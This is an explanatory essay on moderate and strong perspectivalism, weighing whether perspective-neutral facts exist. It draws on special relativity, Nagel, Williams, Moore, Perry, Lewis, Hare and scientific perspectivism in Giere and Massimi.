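# Moderate and Strong Perspectivalism: Can There Be a Third-Person Reality That No Observer Fully Knows?

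## What a perspective is, and what is in dispute

Perspectivalism is a family of philosophical views on which our knowledge of the world, or the facts themselves, depends on a standpoint. These views start from the observation that everyone knows things from a particular place and time, with particular senses, instruments and ideas, and that nobody knows everything. Philosophers disagree about what this implies. Some hold that there is still a third-person reality, a way the world is no matter who describes it, which includes the observers themselves. Others hold that "the way the world is" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the standpoint it is relative to.

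Three people look at an office building from different places. Ana, in the street, sees a glass front and a revolving door. Ben, in the yard behind, sees brick and a fire escape. Chloe, in a helicopter, sees a flat roof with a water tank. Their reports barely overlap, but they describe one building. An architect's plan can show the door, the fire escape and the tank together, and anyone with the plan can work out why each person sees what they do.

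The building is an easy case because we can say what Ana, Ben and Chloe are looking at without relying on any of their views. *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory* (2026) uses the example of an elephant to make the point that if we can say in non-perspectival terms what the perspectives are perspectives on, then talk of perspectives becomes secondary, or even dispensable. The dispute is over whether the world as a whole can also be described in this way. No one can view the world from outside, and anyone who describes it is part of what the description has to cover.

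None of the three people knows the whole building, but each feature mentioned so far is known to one of them. The number of bricks in the rear wall, if nobody ever counted them, is a fact that no one knows. Hardly anyone denies that every observer's knowledge is partial. It is much harder to settle whether there are facts that no observer can know, and whether it makes sense to call them facts if so.

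### Four senses of the word

In the literal sense, a perspective is a place to look from. *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory* points out that no one needs to be in that place, and that the perspective can also include the time and the lighting. A building looks a certain way from the top of a crane at dusk even if no one is on the crane.

A perspective can also be a body of evidence. Two detectives at the same desk have different perspectives on a case if only one has read the laboratory report. People can pool evidence in a way they cannot pool positions. Ben can tell Ana about the fire escape by telephone, and she then knows about it without leaving the street.

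A third meaning of "perspective" is a conceptual scheme, the set of concepts and assumptions through which someone, usually a whole community, interprets what they observe. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists always work within such a framework, which he called a paradigm, and that it shapes their observations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates this with two astronomers at sunset. Tycho Brahe, who believed the earth was at rest, sees the sun go down, while Johannes Kepler, who believed the earth turned, sees the horizon come up. Pooling perspectives is harder here than in the detectives' case, because people with different schemes may mean different things by the same words. On Kuhn's account, even "mass" and "length" have different meanings in Newton's mechanics and Einstein's.

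In physics, a perspective can be a reference frame, which is a system of coordinates for positions and times that a physicist attaches to a body such as the ground, a train or a star. This kind of perspective doesn't require a mind. Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics at Chapman University, explains in *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* (2024) that many physicists and philosophers now generalise this idea by letting any physical system, even an atom, define a perspective for describing everything else.

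The senses matter because people switch between them in the middle of an argument. A reference frame has no beliefs, so it can't be ignorant in the way a detective can. An argument that starts from the limited evidence available to human beings and ends with a claim about what is the case relative to an atom has therefore moved from one sense to another. It may still be a good argument, but it needs an extra premise to connect the two, and that premise needs its own defence.

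### What exists and what anyone can know

The four senses rest on an older distinction between what there is and what someone is in a position to know. The *Scientific Objectivity* entry gives everyday examples. A tree looks different as one walks towards it, but most people think the tree itself stays the same. A room feels hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature does not depend on how either of them feels. The things in a room do not vanish when the lights go off.

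A fact is mind-independent, in the sense used here, if it is not made true by someone perceiving it, believing it or describing it in a certain way. Facts about minds can be mind-independent in this sense. If Ana has a headache, that is a fact about her mind, but Ben's opinion does not make it true, and a complete account of the world would have to include her headache as well as physical things such as buildings.

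"Relative to" is a different idea. A claim is relative to something when its truth depends on that thing, which the sentence may leave out. "The gate is on the left" is neither true nor false until someone supplies a direction of approach, but after that its truth is not a matter of taste.

A fact can be relative without being mind-dependent, and treating the two terms as near-synonyms causes much confusion. Before there was any life, two asteroids had a definite speed relative to each other and a different speed relative to the sun. *The New Tractatus Program* (2026), a defence of the view that facts are perspectival, relies on this point in saying that when a detector registers a value or one atom interacts with another, "the fact is relative, but the relation is real." A fact can also be unknown without being relative to anything, as the uncounted bricks in Ben's wall show. So the view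 that all facts are relative does not automatically make reality mind-dependent, and people's ignorance of something does not show that it is relative.

### Two flashes of a lamp

Special relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and motion, gives a clear example of relative facts in physics. Suppose a spaceship passes a space station at 0.6 of the speed of light, and a lamp on board flashes twice. In the station's reference frame, the flashes happen 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart (a light-second is the distance light travels in one second, about 300,000 kilometres). The observer has already corrected for the time the light takes to arrive, so these differences are not an optical illusion.

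To find the same two quantities in the ship's frame one uses the Lorentz transformation, the rule for converting between frames in steady relative motion. With time in seconds, distance in light-seconds, and the ship's speed $u$ as a fraction of the speed of light, *Space-Time*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, gives it as

$$x' = \frac{x - ut}{\sqrt{1-u^2}}, \qquad t' = \frac{t - ux}{\sqrt{1-u^2}}.$$

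For $u = 0.6$ the square root is 0.8. In the ship's frame, the distance is $(3 - 0.6 \times 5)/0.8 = 0$, as it should be, since the lamp has not moved relative to the ship. The time is $(5 - 0.6 \times 3)/0.8 = 4$.

| | Relative to the station | Relative to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the flashes | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Distance between the flashes | 3 light-seconds | 0 |
| Time squared minus distance squared | 25 − 9 = 16 | 16 − 0 = 16 |

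The time and the distance are relative quantities. They have different values in different frames, and neither frame's values are more correct. The figure in the bottom row, called the squared interval between the two events, is invariant, which means it is the same in every frame. LibreTexts' *Unity of Spacetime* also lists electric charge and particle mass as invariant, and velocity, momentum and energy as relative. The Feynman Lectures compare this to walking round an object. Its apparent width and depth change with every step, and formulas give the new values from the old, but the object is the same and the distance between any two points on it does not change.

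So the observers on the station and on the ship do not contradict each other. The time between the flashes is 5 seconds relative to the station and 4 seconds relative to the ship. The observer on the station can also do the calculation above and will agree that the time is 4 seconds relative to the ship, as will the ship's crew and anyone on a third vessel. That claim is true for everyone, although the unqualified claim "the time is 4 seconds" holds only relative to the ship. A fact about what is the case relative to some perspective is a second-order fact, and in special relativity second-order facts are not themselves relative.

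Whether that carries over to quantum theory is contested. Relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation that the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in the 1990s, holds that physical systems have properties only relative to other systems, and its defenders often introduce it by analogy with Einstein's theory. *A quintet of quandaries* (2021) objects that the analogy fails, because in Rovelli's interpretation relations themselves are no longer absolute and so lose the intuitive features they have in relativity. The reply, *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* (2021), accepts that the analogy is incomplete and calls making facts relative a "drastic" generalisation of relativity. If relations are not absolute either, then "relative to Bob, the result was up" may itself hold only relative to someone. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations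 of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) calls this possibility "iteration of relativization" and admits that it is harder to understand than the relativity of a single result.

The interpretation of the number 16 is also open to dispute. It could be a property that the two flashes have without reference to any frame. More cautiously, it could be a value that they have relative to each frame, and that happens to be the same in every one. Both interpretations are consistent with the calculation, but only the first makes the interval a perspective-neutral fact, meaning one that does not hold merely relative to some perspective.

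In special relativity, limits on what observers can know are separate from dependence on a frame of reference. Light from the star Alpha Centauri takes about four years to reach the earth, so astronomers see the star as it was four years ago and nobody here can find out what it is doing now. Waiting four years removes that limit. But which moment in the star's history counts as "now" also depends on the frame, so even somebody with a complete record of every event in both places would have to choose a frame before saying which event on the star was simultaneous with a given event on earth.

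### Three readings of a slogan

Perspectivalists often say that there is no "view from nowhere", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for a description of the world that depends on no particular standpoint. People who say this may mean any of three things.

They may mean that nobody can occupy such a standpoint, because every knower has a particular position that affects what they know. This is the access reading, which concerns only knowers. It is the core of epistemic perspectivalism, the claim that knowledge always depends on a perspective. The architect who drew the plan of the building had to stand somewhere to take the measurements, but that does not imply that the building has no shape of its own.

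They may mean that no description in terms of experience is a view from nowhere. On this description reading, any account of how things would look, sound or register to an observer is an account from some perspective. A building, for example, can only be seen from some direction. Adlam suggests this is a natural way to understand the word "view". This reading leaves open whether there are more abstract descriptions that are not views in this sense.

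Or they may mean that there are no perspective-neutral facts: nothing is the case except relative to some perspective. This is the fact reading.

The flashing lamp shows that someone can accept the slogan on the access and description readings and reject it on the fact reading. They can agree that every observer is in motion relative to something and measures from there, and that an interval of 16 does not look like anything until one picks a frame and turns it into seconds and kilometres. They can still hold that the interval is a plain fact about the two flashes. It is harder to accept the fact reading and reject the other two. If every fact is relative to a perspective, then so are the facts about what one could experience, and it would be odd if knowledge of them were not.

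The two positions differ over the fact reading. Strong perspectivalism is the claim that all facts about physical reality hold only relative to a perspective. *Tractatus Quanticum* (2025) states it this way: "Each fact is a fact from a perspective." Moderate perspectivalism is the claim that empirically meaningful facts hold relative to a perspective, but some perspective-neutral facts may also exist. Empirically meaningful facts are those that describe things in terms of what a realistic observer could directly experience. In both definitions, the perspective may belong to any physical system.

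### Where the ideas come from

The image of one thing with many aspects goes back at least to Leibniz's *Monadology*, begun in 1714. Leibniz held that the world consists of simple substances, "monads", each of which represents the whole universe from its own point of view. He compares them to views of a town that looks quite different from each side. There seem to be as many universes as monads, but all are perspectives on a single one. Monads differ "not in their object, but in the mode of their knowledge of the object". Each represents everything, but represents distinctly only the small part that is nearest or greatest in relation to it. A monad that represented the whole distinctly would be a god. Leibniz believed in God, so his universe does have a knower who misses nothing. A modern reader who leaves God out has to ask whether there is still a single universe that all the perspectives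 represent.

Friedrich Nietzsche, in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), attacked the idea of a knower without a standpoint, which he compared to an eye that looks in no direction. He wrote that there is "only a perspectival seeing, only a perspectival 'knowing'", and that the more eyes one can bring to a matter, the more complete one's "objectivity" about it will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche* takes this as evidence that he valued having many perspectives on a single question. What he meant by a perspective is disputed. *Knowledge (Erkenntniss) and Affect in Nietzsche* (Boddicker, 2021) reports Lanier Anderson's view that Nietzsche's perspectives are conceptual schemes, and argues instead that they are rooted in feelings and emotions. On either interpretation, the passage is about how people come to know things, so it supports the access reading of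 the slogan but does not by itself establish the fact reading.

The slogan's wording comes from Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), whose title refers to thinking about the world from "nowhere in particular". Nagel did not reject that ambition. His problem was how to combine one person's perspective with "an objective view of that same world, the person and his viewpoint included", a passage Bernard Williams quoted in *A Passion for the Beyond* in the London Review of Books.

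Adlam named the strong and moderate positions in 2024, adding the word "physical" to both to distinguish them from views about knowledge. She complained that writers on the foundations of physics tended to go from the slogan to the fact reading without considering anything in between. She acknowledged that some who sound like strong perspectivalists may have meant the moderate view, since nobody had asked them to choose.

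## The ideal of a description from no point of view

The philosophers most opposed to strong perspectivalism think that someone could, in principle, describe the world from no point of view at all. Among them, Bernard Williams in *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), Thomas Nagel in *The View from Nowhere*, and A. W. Moore in *Points of View* (1997) worked out this ideal in detail. They asked whether the idea makes sense and whether people already rely on it when they claim to know something. None of them claimed that anyone has completed such a description.

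### Williams's argument from knowledge

Williams begins with the thought that "knowledge is of what is there anyway." John Cottingham, in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* (2025), finds this idea straightforward in everyday use but surprisingly elusive on reflection.

Suppose A and B each know something about the world but represent it differently. They may be standing in different places, or they may both predict the movements of the planets correctly with different but geometrically equivalent systems. If both have knowledge, there must be some way to understand how their representations can be of one reality. That requires a wider conception of the world, one that contains A, B and both representations. But whoever forms it has beliefs, concepts and senses of their own, so the same question comes up about how the wider conception relates to other people's. Williams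 thinks it must be possible to keep widening the conception until it covers everything that counts as knowledge. He called the result the "absolute conception" of reality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes as a representation of the world that "includes, explains, and rationally interrelates all other possible representations". Williams concludes that if knowledge is possible at all, the absolute conception must be possible too.

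Williams saw that this leads to a dilemma. If the absolute conception is only "whatever it is that all these representations represent", it is empty. If it has definite content, a critic can reply that it is just another of our representations. Descartes could avoid this dilemma because he believed that God guarantees the match between clear human thinking and the world. Williams thought Descartes's proofs of God failed, and he turned to science instead. He adopted the American philosopher Charles Peirce's idea that inquirers who keep investigating will converge on the same answers. Investigators with different eyes might have no concept of green, but they could still discover mass and shape. A description that used only concepts like mass and shape would not be peculiarly human.

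Williams also required that the best explanation of the agreement be that things really are that way. He thought that science, unlike ethics, could meet this condition.

Hilary Putnam, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, doubted that a description in the language of physics could do everything Williams asked of it. The idea works well in optics, where the laws can explain why two people at the top and bottom of a hill look tiny to each other, given their sizes and positions. But a physicist cannot explain the relation between supply and demand, because nobody can define those terms in the language of physics. Talk of belief and meaning raises the same difficulty, and Williams himself accepted that nobody can reduce it to physics. A purely physical description could therefore include the bodies of A and B, but apparently not the fact that A and B represent anything.

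Moore defends Williams by arguing that he needs the absolute conception to supply only part of the explanation. A full account of how people came to know that water contains hydrogen has to include the fact that it does. Chemistry can supply that fact, and psychology and history can supply the rest. This answers Putnam, but it means that the absolute conception no longer explains other perspectives by itself, so it does not meet the encyclopedia's definition.

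### Nagel's series of steps

Nagel treats objectivity as a matter of degree. A view is more objective the less it depends on the individual's position and character, and on the kind of creature they are. To reach a more objective view, a person steps back from their first view and forms a new one that includes the first view and its relation to the rest of the world. The first view then counts as an appearance, which the new one may explain, correct or confirm. The person can step back from the new view in the same way.

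Suppose Ana touches a steel railing and a wooden door on a cold morning, and the railing feels colder. She can step back and include her own hand in the description. The railing and the door are at the same temperature, but steel draws heat out of warm skin faster than wood does. She can step back again and describe temperature as the motion of molecules, without referring to skin. These later accounts still explain the original feeling, by showing why steel would feel cold to a creature with warm hands.

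Nagel, who gave the view from nowhere its name, did not think this procedure works for everything. A description that abstracts from a creature's point of view leaves out what its experience is like for the creature. He used the term "false objectification" for attempts to force one successful kind of objectivity on matters it does not suit. In a passage Adlam quotes, he recommends that one "hold the opposition clearly in one's mind without suppressing either element".

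The steps he describes might also go on forever, with people reaching more and more objective views that are each still from some point of view. Moore tries to show, without relying on such steps, that a description from no point of view is possible.

### Moore's argument, premise by premise

For Moore, a representation is anything with a content that makes it true or false, such as a belief or an assertion. A representation is absolute if its content can simply be added to that of any other. Most everyday remarks fail this test. In *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, Moore imagines truly saying "It is humid" on 25 June and "It is snowing" on 25 December. Nobody can report what made both remarks true by saying "It is humid and it is snowing", because the dates have to be added first. Moore counts far more than places and times as points of view, including a species' sensory apparatus, so on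 his account "lemons are yellow" is also from a point of view.

Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. True representations are of a reality that is there anyway, whether or not anyone represents it.
2. That reality is unified, so a single conception could indicate what makes every true representation true, in a way that helps to show how they all fit together.
3. For any point of view, there could be true representations from a rival point of view that one cannot simply add to representations from the original one.
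4. A conception that shows how representations from two rival points of view fit together is not itself from either of them.

If the single conception in premise 2 were from some point of view, that point of view would have a rival (premise 3), and the conception would have to cover true representations from both. It would then not be from that point of view (premise 4). The same reasoning applies to any point of view, so the conception is from none, and absolute representations are possible.

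Strong perspectivalists will reject Moore's first premise. In "Cat's Whiskers", his review of Moore's book in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor pointed out that followers of Kuhn will not grant Moore a ready-made world, because they think people with different paradigms live in different worlds. Moore accepts that he cannot prove the premise. He thinks it is built into the ordinary concepts of knowledge and reality, much as it is built into Euclid's geometry that two points have at most one straight line between them, so anyone who denies it is using different concepts. But mathematicians found good uses for non-Euclidean geometry, and Moore allows that philosophers might also have reasons to change their concepts, so he can rely on his premise only with people who want to keep the ordinary ones.

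Some philosophers deny the unity of reality. Nelson Goodman, in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), preferred to say that when two true descriptions conflict, they are true of different worlds that do not combine into one. Some philosophers of time hold a similar view about the present. If it is humid today, they say, people can state the fact that makes "It is humid today" true only today. People who say "It was humid yesterday" tomorrow will state a related but different fact. This view appeals to people who think the future is open, because it lets them say that nothing is yet the case about tomorrow's weather. Moore rejects it as a departure from how people normally think and speak, though he grants that normal ways of thinking can turn out to need changing.

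The wording of the unity premise also matters, because the argument needs more than the claim that for any two true representations, some conception covers both. Williams's story about A and B makes that claim plausible, but the conception that covers A and B might be from C's point of view, and the one that covers A, B and C from D's. Similarly, there is no largest whole number, even though every whole number has a larger one. Moore himself notes in *The Metaphysics of Perspective* that people might always need some point of view or other to convey what makes a perspectival claim true, even if they never need a particular one. Ruling that out requires the stronger premise that a single conception covers every true representation, which is much closer to the conclusion the argument was meant to establish.

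Premise 3 fails if there is a point of view with no rivals. Fodor describes such a position, transcendental idealism, which goes back to Kant. On this view, perhaps all true perspectives can be merged, but the result is still relative to "our point of view as rational inquirers". Sancho-Adamson, in *Public Reason* (2022), reports that Moore rejects this position but considers it a serious alternative to his own. The position is hard to state because saying that we can represent the world only from the inquirers' point of view contrasts the world as we represent it with the world as it is otherwise, which nobody can represent if the theory is true.

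A critic of premise 4 can say that people account for rival views from within their own all the time. Moore agrees that scientists have to use some set of concepts, and that their concepts have a history, but he denies that a set of concepts is automatically a point of view. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which one person measures the diameter of a solid ball with callipers and another runs a tape measure round it and divides by π. Each can explain why the other's answer is right. By contrast, Moore thinks that people who live by one society's ethical concepts cannot use them to show how their own ethical knowledge fits with that of a society with incompatible concepts. To do that, they would have to stand back from both and turn to history or anthropology. This gives a test for what counts as a point of view, but the test comes from the argument itself. Moore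 admits that this is circular but says the circle is not vicious.

Fodor made the opposite complaint, that objectivity was easy and Moore had made it look hard by accepting that all meaning depends on an outlook. His example was his cat, which has long whiskers, and doesn't have them from a perspective or relative to a conceptual system. The example is effective against the idea that describing a cat already takes an outlook on life. It is less convincing as an example of a perspective-neutral fact, since length differs between reference frames.

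### Three claims in one ideal

If Moore's argument succeeds, it shows that some descriptions are from no point of view. He is clear that it does not show how much they can cover, and he has to add the more ambitious claim that "any fact can be conveyed from no point of view". People who attack or defend the view from nowhere often conflate such claims, so it helps to separate three of them.

- Existence: there is a perspective-neutral reality.
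- Completeness: a neutral description of that reality would leave nothing out.
- Fundamentality: the neutral description is the most fundamental one, and whatever is true from a perspective is true because of what it describes.

Adlam calls the traditional picture, in which a wholly third-person description is both complete and fundamental, "Cartesian-Hegelian". She thinks that quantum theory and relativity give good reasons to question it. Strong perspectivalists reject it by denying that there is a neutral reality, while Adlam's moderate view accepts a neutral reality but treats neutral and perspectival facts as equally fundamental. She quotes the philosophers of physics Michael Cuffaro and Stephan Hartmann, who write that modern physics has taught us "there is a limit to the usefulness of pursuing this ideal". Taken literally, that is no reason to deny a neutral reality, which could exist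 even if the ideal of describing it has limited use as a guide to research.

Someone can accept that a description from no point of view exists without accepting that it is complete or more fundamental than descriptions from particular points of view. In the flashing lamp example from the previous section, a physicist who takes the squared interval to be perspective-neutral can still think that the 5 seconds measured on the station are as basic a part of the world as the interval. Nagel believes in a world that contains all of us and that we can describe with increasing detachment, but he thinks such a description is incomplete because it leaves out what experiences are like.

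Putnam's example from economics distinguishes completeness from fundamentality. No event in a market breaks a law of physics, so one might well think that physical facts determine everything that happens there. Yet a physicist's description would never mention supply or demand. Whether that description is incomplete depends on whether a complete description must state every truth or only determine it. Moore requires only that a description "convey" the facts, by which he means a kind of implication that need not express them in the same words.

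### Knowing everything except who one is

The best-known test of completeness comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each circuit. Eventually Perry realised that the sack was in his own trolley, and he stopped to deal with it.

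Perry stopped when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making one. If he had forgotten his own name, he might even have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept walking. An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", which picks out different things depending on who uses it, where and when. Perry's indexical is essential because the explanation of why he stopped fails if a name or description replaces the "I". To repair the explanation, one has to add that Perry believed he himself was that person, which brings back the "I".

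Even a complete description of the supermarket might not have given Perry the shopper the information he lacked. David Lewis supports this point in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that perhaps they see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are seeing it from.

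For Lewis a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. Someone who knows every true proposition has ruled out every world except the actual one, $w$. The gods have done this. But each still has two possibilities open about himself,

$$(w, \text{the god on the tallest mountain}) \quad \text{and} \quad (w, \text{the god on the coldest mountain}).$$

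Philosophers call such pairs centred worlds. If a god found out who he was, he would rule out one pair, but $w$ appears in both, so he would learn nothing about which world is actual. Lewis concluded that this kind of knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain, rather than in knowing a proposition.

If the story is coherent, a neutral description can be complete in Lewis's sense and still not give a person all the knowledge they need. For example, a god who learned that an avalanche was about to hit the tallest mountain would not know whether to move.

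It is much less clear that any fact is missing. People who think so can argue that the god would learn something true that was not in the description he already had. Their opponents deny that new knowledge always needs a new fact. Ancient astronomers who discovered that the morning star is the evening star learned something important, but there was only ever one planet. Perry treated the sugar case similarly. He distinguished what a person believes from the state in which they believe it, and used the state to explain the change in behaviour. Moore makes a similar point about time. A full history of the world without tenses would not let anyone know what is happening now, but he thinks there is a good sense in which it would convey what is happening now, because it includes the events of this moment.

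The comparison with the planet is imperfect, because the astronomers could have settled their question with more neutral information, such as the planet's orbit, while the gods already have all such information. Robert Stalnaker has argued that the gods must be ignorant of some proposition. On his view, there is another possible world just like theirs except that the two gods have changed places, and they do not know which of these worlds they are in. Lewis's defenders can answer by stipulating that the gods also know which world they are in. A god might then know that the individual named Alpha is the one on the tallest mountain and still wonder whether he is Alpha.

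None of this undermines the existence claim. Lewis's story assumes a world that is the same for both gods, since otherwise they would have nothing to know everything about.

### Hare's first-personal facts

Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, argues in *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009) that some facts are missing from any neutral description. He calls this view egocentric presentism. Suppose that Ana has a headache and Ben has a toothache. A neutral description can record that the headache is present to Ana and the toothache is present to Ben. According to Hare, Ana can truly add that her headache is simply present, without being present "to" anyone, and that Ben's toothache is not. He compares this with time. Many people think that when an event is happening now, this is a further fact beyond the fact that it happens on a certain date. Hare thinks that simple presence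 also helps make sense of why people care more about their own pain than about other people's.

On Hare's view, presence is not relative to a perspective, so he is not a strong perspectivalist. It is true absolutely that the headache is present, but a description from no point of view would omit this fact. Being relative to a perspective is therefore different from being statable only from a perspective, and an argument for one is not by itself an argument for the other.

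But Ben can say the same about his toothache. If he and Ana are both right, presence looks relative, and the neutral description already includes it by recording that the headache is present to Ana and the toothache to Ben. If only Ana is right, she is uniquely special, which is a mild form of solipsism. Hare accepts something like this second result and tries to make it less alarming. Ana can agree that, from Ben's point of view, the toothache is simply present, just as people today agree that in 1900 the events of 1900 were happening now. This will reassure only readers who already think the present moment is special in more than a relative sense.

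## Perspective-bound knowledge of a perspective-independent world

Perspectival realists believe that there is one world to describe, but doubt that science will ever describe it from no point of view. They hold that scientific knowledge depends on the instruments, models and standards of the people who produce it, while the world itself does not. A perspective in this sense usually belongs to a scientific community. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere began the current debate with *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), and the philosopher Michela Massimi has since tried to make the position more clearly realist.

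### Giere's argument from colour vision

The colour a person sees depends on the surface, the light falling on it and the cells in the person's eyes. Most people are trichromats, with three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, and an animal with a different set would see the same surface differently. Giere concludes that colours are real but perspectival. People with normal eyesight mostly agree about them, but a tomato has no colour except in relation to some kind of visual system.

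Giere argues that scientific instruments resemble eyes in two ways, which Votsis (2012), in *Putting Realism in Perspectivism*, calls focus and contribution. Focus means that an instrument responds only to some inputs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* gives Giere's example of two brain scanners. A CAT scanner uses X-rays and shows the brain's structure, while a PET scanner detects gamma rays and shows which parts are active. Contribution means that the output depends partly on the instrument's make-up. For example, a scanning tunnelling microscope blurs surface details narrower than about 0.1 nanometres, so a smooth patch in the picture may be due to the microscope. He thinks careful calibration can reduce this contribution but never remove it.

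Giere then extends the argument to theories, which he treats as families of models. A physicist who models a swinging weight as a single point chooses to leave out its size. According to Giere, scientists compare such models with models of their data, never directly with the world, and they can claim at most that a model is similar enough to its target for their purposes. To be simply true, a model would have to fit the world perfectly in every respect. He concludes that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective".

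This conclusion does not follow from focus. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, compares the case to a witness's oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The oath includes the whole truth separately because a witness can say something true without saying everything. Similarly, experimenters whose detectors register only charge and motion can learn that charged bodies exert forces on each other, and a fuller description of them would not make that false.

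Contribution is a more serious problem, because an instrument that adds something to its output might mislead people about the world, though it won't necessarily do so. Human beings can't sense gamma rays, so a detector has to turn them into a picture or numbers before anyone can learn anything from them. Votsis argues that realists should worry only if such contributions always distort the signal so badly that no information about the world survives, and he knows of no argument that they do. Chakravartty adds that light and electron microscopes produce very different pictures of a cell, but biologists can use both to confirm that it contains certain structures.

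Giere denies that "the sky is blue" is an objective truth, and says instead that the sky appears blue to normal human trichromats. As Votsis points out, the second claim is true for everyone, including a colour-blind person who has learned how other people's eyes work. Giere's argument does not show that this second-order fact is itself relative to a perspective.

### Three commitments of scientific realism

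Scientific realism is, roughly, the view that successful science gives people knowledge of a world that exists whatever they think about it. Following the philosopher Stathis Psillos, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three commitments:

- Metaphysical: there is a world independent of minds and theories.
- Epistemic: people can have justified true beliefs about that world.
- Semantic: scientific terms and theories refer to things in it.

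Giere's views are compatible with the first commitment, but he does not argue for it. He and Paul Teller, another perspectivist, told Chakravartty in correspondence that they would rather say that non-perspectival facts are beyond our grasp than that there are none. This means they accept the access reading of "there is no view from nowhere", which makes it hard for them to keep the epistemic commitment.

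In *Perspectivism*, Massimi (2017) defines perspectivism as a family of views on which scientific knowledge is situated historically (as a product of its period), culturally (as a product of a particular research tradition), or both. She states explicitly that this is a view about knowledge, not a claim that scientific facts are perspectival.

Ancient Greek astronomers explained the motions of the planets by supposing that crystalline spheres carried them. Massimi says that these spheres were never real for anyone, because there are no such spheres in nature and no community can make its own claims true. A thoroughgoing relativist, by contrast, might say that the spheres were real for the Greeks. Massimi also thinks that the theory eventually failed by the Greeks' own standards, which included stable circular orbits and agreement with astronomical data.

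| | Mind-independent world | Knowledge of that world | Reference to things in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giere | Compatible with his view, but not defended | Claims are true only within a perspective | Replaced by similarity between model and target |
| Teller | Accepted | Approximate truth, within a context | Looser than realists usually suppose |
| Massimi in 2017 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, though context helps to settle what a term refers to |

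### From perspectival truth to perspectival justification

Perspectivists have linked truth to perspectives in different ways. Massimi describes Giere as making truth relative, so that a claim is true or false only within a family of models. Teller thinks that science cannot attain exact truth and instead offers useful but imprecise pictures. Alexander Rueger does not make truth relative but reinterprets what models describe. He says that when a model seems to describe a property a system has on its own, it really describes the system's relation to a perspective.

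In the version Massimi defends, both there and in *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018), a scientific perspective is a "context of use", which sets standards for its own claims, such as precision and agreement with data. It is also a "context of assessment", from which scientists can judge the claims of other perspectives. A measurement precise enough for Newton might not satisfy a particle physicist today, but both would reject one they considered imprecise. Later scientists can therefore check whether an older claim still meets its original standards.

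Massimi illustrates this with a claim about water's viscosity, its resistance to flowing. Scientists can test the claim with the equations of fluid flow or with experiments on samples, and what counts as a good test depends on their field. But whether the claim is true depends on the water itself. The figure in her example, 1.983 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, is close to the viscosity of air and about fifty times too low for water at room temperature, so it is wrong from any perspective.

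Massimi calls these standards "truth-conditions", which is confusing because philosophers normally use that term for what the world must be like for a claim to be true. If truth-conditions in that sense varied with perspective, truth would vary too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets her as saying that perspectives affect how people find out whether a claim is true, but not whether it is true.

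Her book *Perspectival Realism* (2022) says this more plainly. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she writes that truth is correspondence with the way the world is, and that only justification is perspectival. She also writes that "scientific perspectives do not offer perspectival facts". She now treats a perspective as the actual practice of a scientific community at a given time, including the methods it uses to reach its claims and to justify their reliability.

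The book also narrows Massimi's epistemic commitment. In 2017 she held that accepting a theory involves believing it to be true, but in 2022 she called herself a realist about phenomena rather than about theories or unobservable entities. In a critical notice of the book, Potochnik asks whether this account does justice to how communities shape scientific knowledge, and whether a perspectival realist should expect nature to contain a single set of kinds for science to find.

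### Many models of one nucleus

Scientists often use several models of the same thing, and these models seem to contradict each other. If scientists infer from a model's success that it is at least partly true, and two successful models attribute incompatible properties to one target, the target appears to have both. In *Perspectival modeling*, Massimi (2018) discusses the atomic nucleus, which physicists describe in several ways.

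In the liquid drop model, the nucleus is a drop of incompressible fluid. The model accounts well for the energy a nucleus releases when it splits. In the shell model, protons and neutrons occupy concentric shells, which explains why nuclei with certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, such as 2, 8, 20, 28 and 50, are unusually stable. In the cluster model, equal and even numbers of protons and neutrons group together inside the nucleus. Other models start from quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

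A perspectivist might say that each model of the nucleus is correct from its own perspective. Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of science, objected in 2011 that physicists already know the nucleus is a quantum object. The liquid drop model treats it as a classical one, so the model's successes cannot show that it describes the nucleus correctly. Physicists also could not explain why the shell model, which does treat the nucleus as quantum, fails in some cases. Morrison counted thirty inconsistent models, which even in combination did not answer basic questions about the force that holds a nucleus together. She concluded that perspectivism about them was "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that models are tools for prediction that nobody should take literally.

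Water is an easier case. Physicists model it as a continuous fluid to explain waves and as a collection of moving particles to explain how a dye spreads through it. But they know that water consists of molecules, and they can derive its viscosity from the average flow of those molecules. This gives them a single account of why the continuous model works and where it stops working. Morrison complains that nuclear physics had no comparable account to connect its models.

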